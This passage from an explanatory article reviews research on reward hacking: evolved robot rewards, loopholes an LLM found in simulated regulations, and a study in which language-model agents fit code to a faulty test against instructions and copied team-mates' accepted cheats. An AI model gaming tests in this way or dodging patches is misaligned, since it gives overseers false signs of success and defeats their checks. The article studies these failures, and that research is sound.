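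Averaging also slows the spread of an exploit that only one copy has found. If one copy scores far above 29 equal ones, its Z is √29, or about 5.4. With the settings used for the conciseness task, the parent moves only about 9 per cent of the way towards that copy. AlphaEvolve and similar systems breed from individual programs, so they don't slow exploits in this way.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for their explanation of why the methods differ. The hacking result comes from one task, one model and one reinforcement learning method, with four runs per setting. A stronger test would include a hack that survives small changes to the weights. If their explanation is correct, the evolution strategy should fail in that case too.

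### Evolving the reward and patching its loopholes

Hand-written rewards are often flawed, and evolution might produce better ones. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tried this for a simulated robot that had to cross a crowd of up to 20 people. A language model wrote and modified reward functions, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot on them.

Training a robot with every candidate reward function would have taken too long, so Zhao and colleagues began the search with a faster test. They used a fixed rule to rank recordings of robots crossing crowds by success, then progress, then collisions. A reward function scored well if it ranked the recordings in a similar order. In later stages, they trained small networks and finally full-sized ones.

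The table compares the evolved reward with the hand-written reward of CrowdNav++, an existing navigation method. Each reward was used to train the same kind of network, in a setting where people could change destination along the way.

| | Hand-written reward | Evolved reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 89.4% | 93.2% |
| Collided with a person | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Time spent in people's predicted paths | 4.2% | 7.7% |

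The evolved reward produced fewer collisions but nearly doubled the time the robot spent in people's way. The rule that ranked the recordings covered success, progress and collisions, which the designers had put first. It left out this kind of intrusion, which they had treated as secondary. Because the reward was evolved, the designers chose the measures used to judge it instead of choosing the reward itself.

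The choice of measure can decide which method appears better. In a longer run, Guo and colleagues' evolved program landed the spacecraft in 70 per cent of trials, against 60 per cent for a network trained by reinforcement learning. But the network's average reward was higher, at 214 points compared with 144. An engineer who cares only about safe landings might choose the program. However, if Guo and colleagues tested each controller ten times, as they did when scoring candidates, the program's lead was a single landing.

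Designers can also start with a flawed score and close each loophole as it appears. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, automated this process in simulated versions of real regulations. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose profitable strategies, and turned each successful exploit into a new written rule. In one case the reward was a point for every dollar an air traveller saved. The model proposed buying a cheaper ticket to somewhere farther away and getting off at the stopover.

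In five environments they continued for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many of the patches banned only the visible form of an exploit and not the underlying mechanism, so a reworded version could pass. Ofria's self-copying programs had similarly evaded his first two tests.

Liu and colleagues also tried EvoPrompt, which uses a language model to mutate and recombine written strategies. It rediscovered 53 per cent of the loopholes that regulators had closed, compared with 61 per cent for reinforcement learning. When the strategies faced a growing set of shared patches, many of EvoPrompt's seemingly different ones failed together, as if they were versions of the same idea. Language models simulated the consequences and matched strategies to known loopholes, so the experiment is better evidence about patching scores than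 about real institutions.

All these methods still need a standard that the search cannot change. For the crowd robot, people set that standard when they decided what to measure and in what order. AlphaEvolve's users often applied it by looking at a result and recognising it as a cheat.

In mathematics, evolved programs can sometimes be checked more strictly, by formal proof. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many prime numbers. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that it worked in general, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. A program that scored well only by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator would fail this check. But a proof checker can confirm only the exact statement it is given, and few people could define a goal such as "a considerate robot" that precisely.

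### Cheating that spreads without offspring

An exploit can also spread through a group of agents that aren't evolving. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In some conditions, agents could read a shared record of their team-mates' code. The table gives results from several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

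| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team-mates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A team-mate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also cheated without one. Among single agents with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this.

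In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, whereas with warnings it ended at 12 per cent. In smaller teams, a warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

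By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents in Vaid's teams copied the idea of cheating from each other but wrote their own code to do it. The models' weights stayed fixed, and no agent had offspring. A rejected cheat stayed in the record, where other agents could still learn from it, whereas a program that the evaluator rejects in a bred population normally leaves no descendants.

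Copied cheating was also less persistent than an inherited flaw. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

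An evolutionary search could spread exploits through both inheritance and copying. In the searches that Oved and colleagues analysed, the prompts contained other programs from the archive besides the parent, so a language model could copy an exploit from a program that was not an ancestor of the new one. Vaid did not test this, and leaves open whether deleting a rejected exploit from the shared record would stop it from spreading. If it would, designers of such searches should keep rejected programs out of the prompts as well as the pool of parents.
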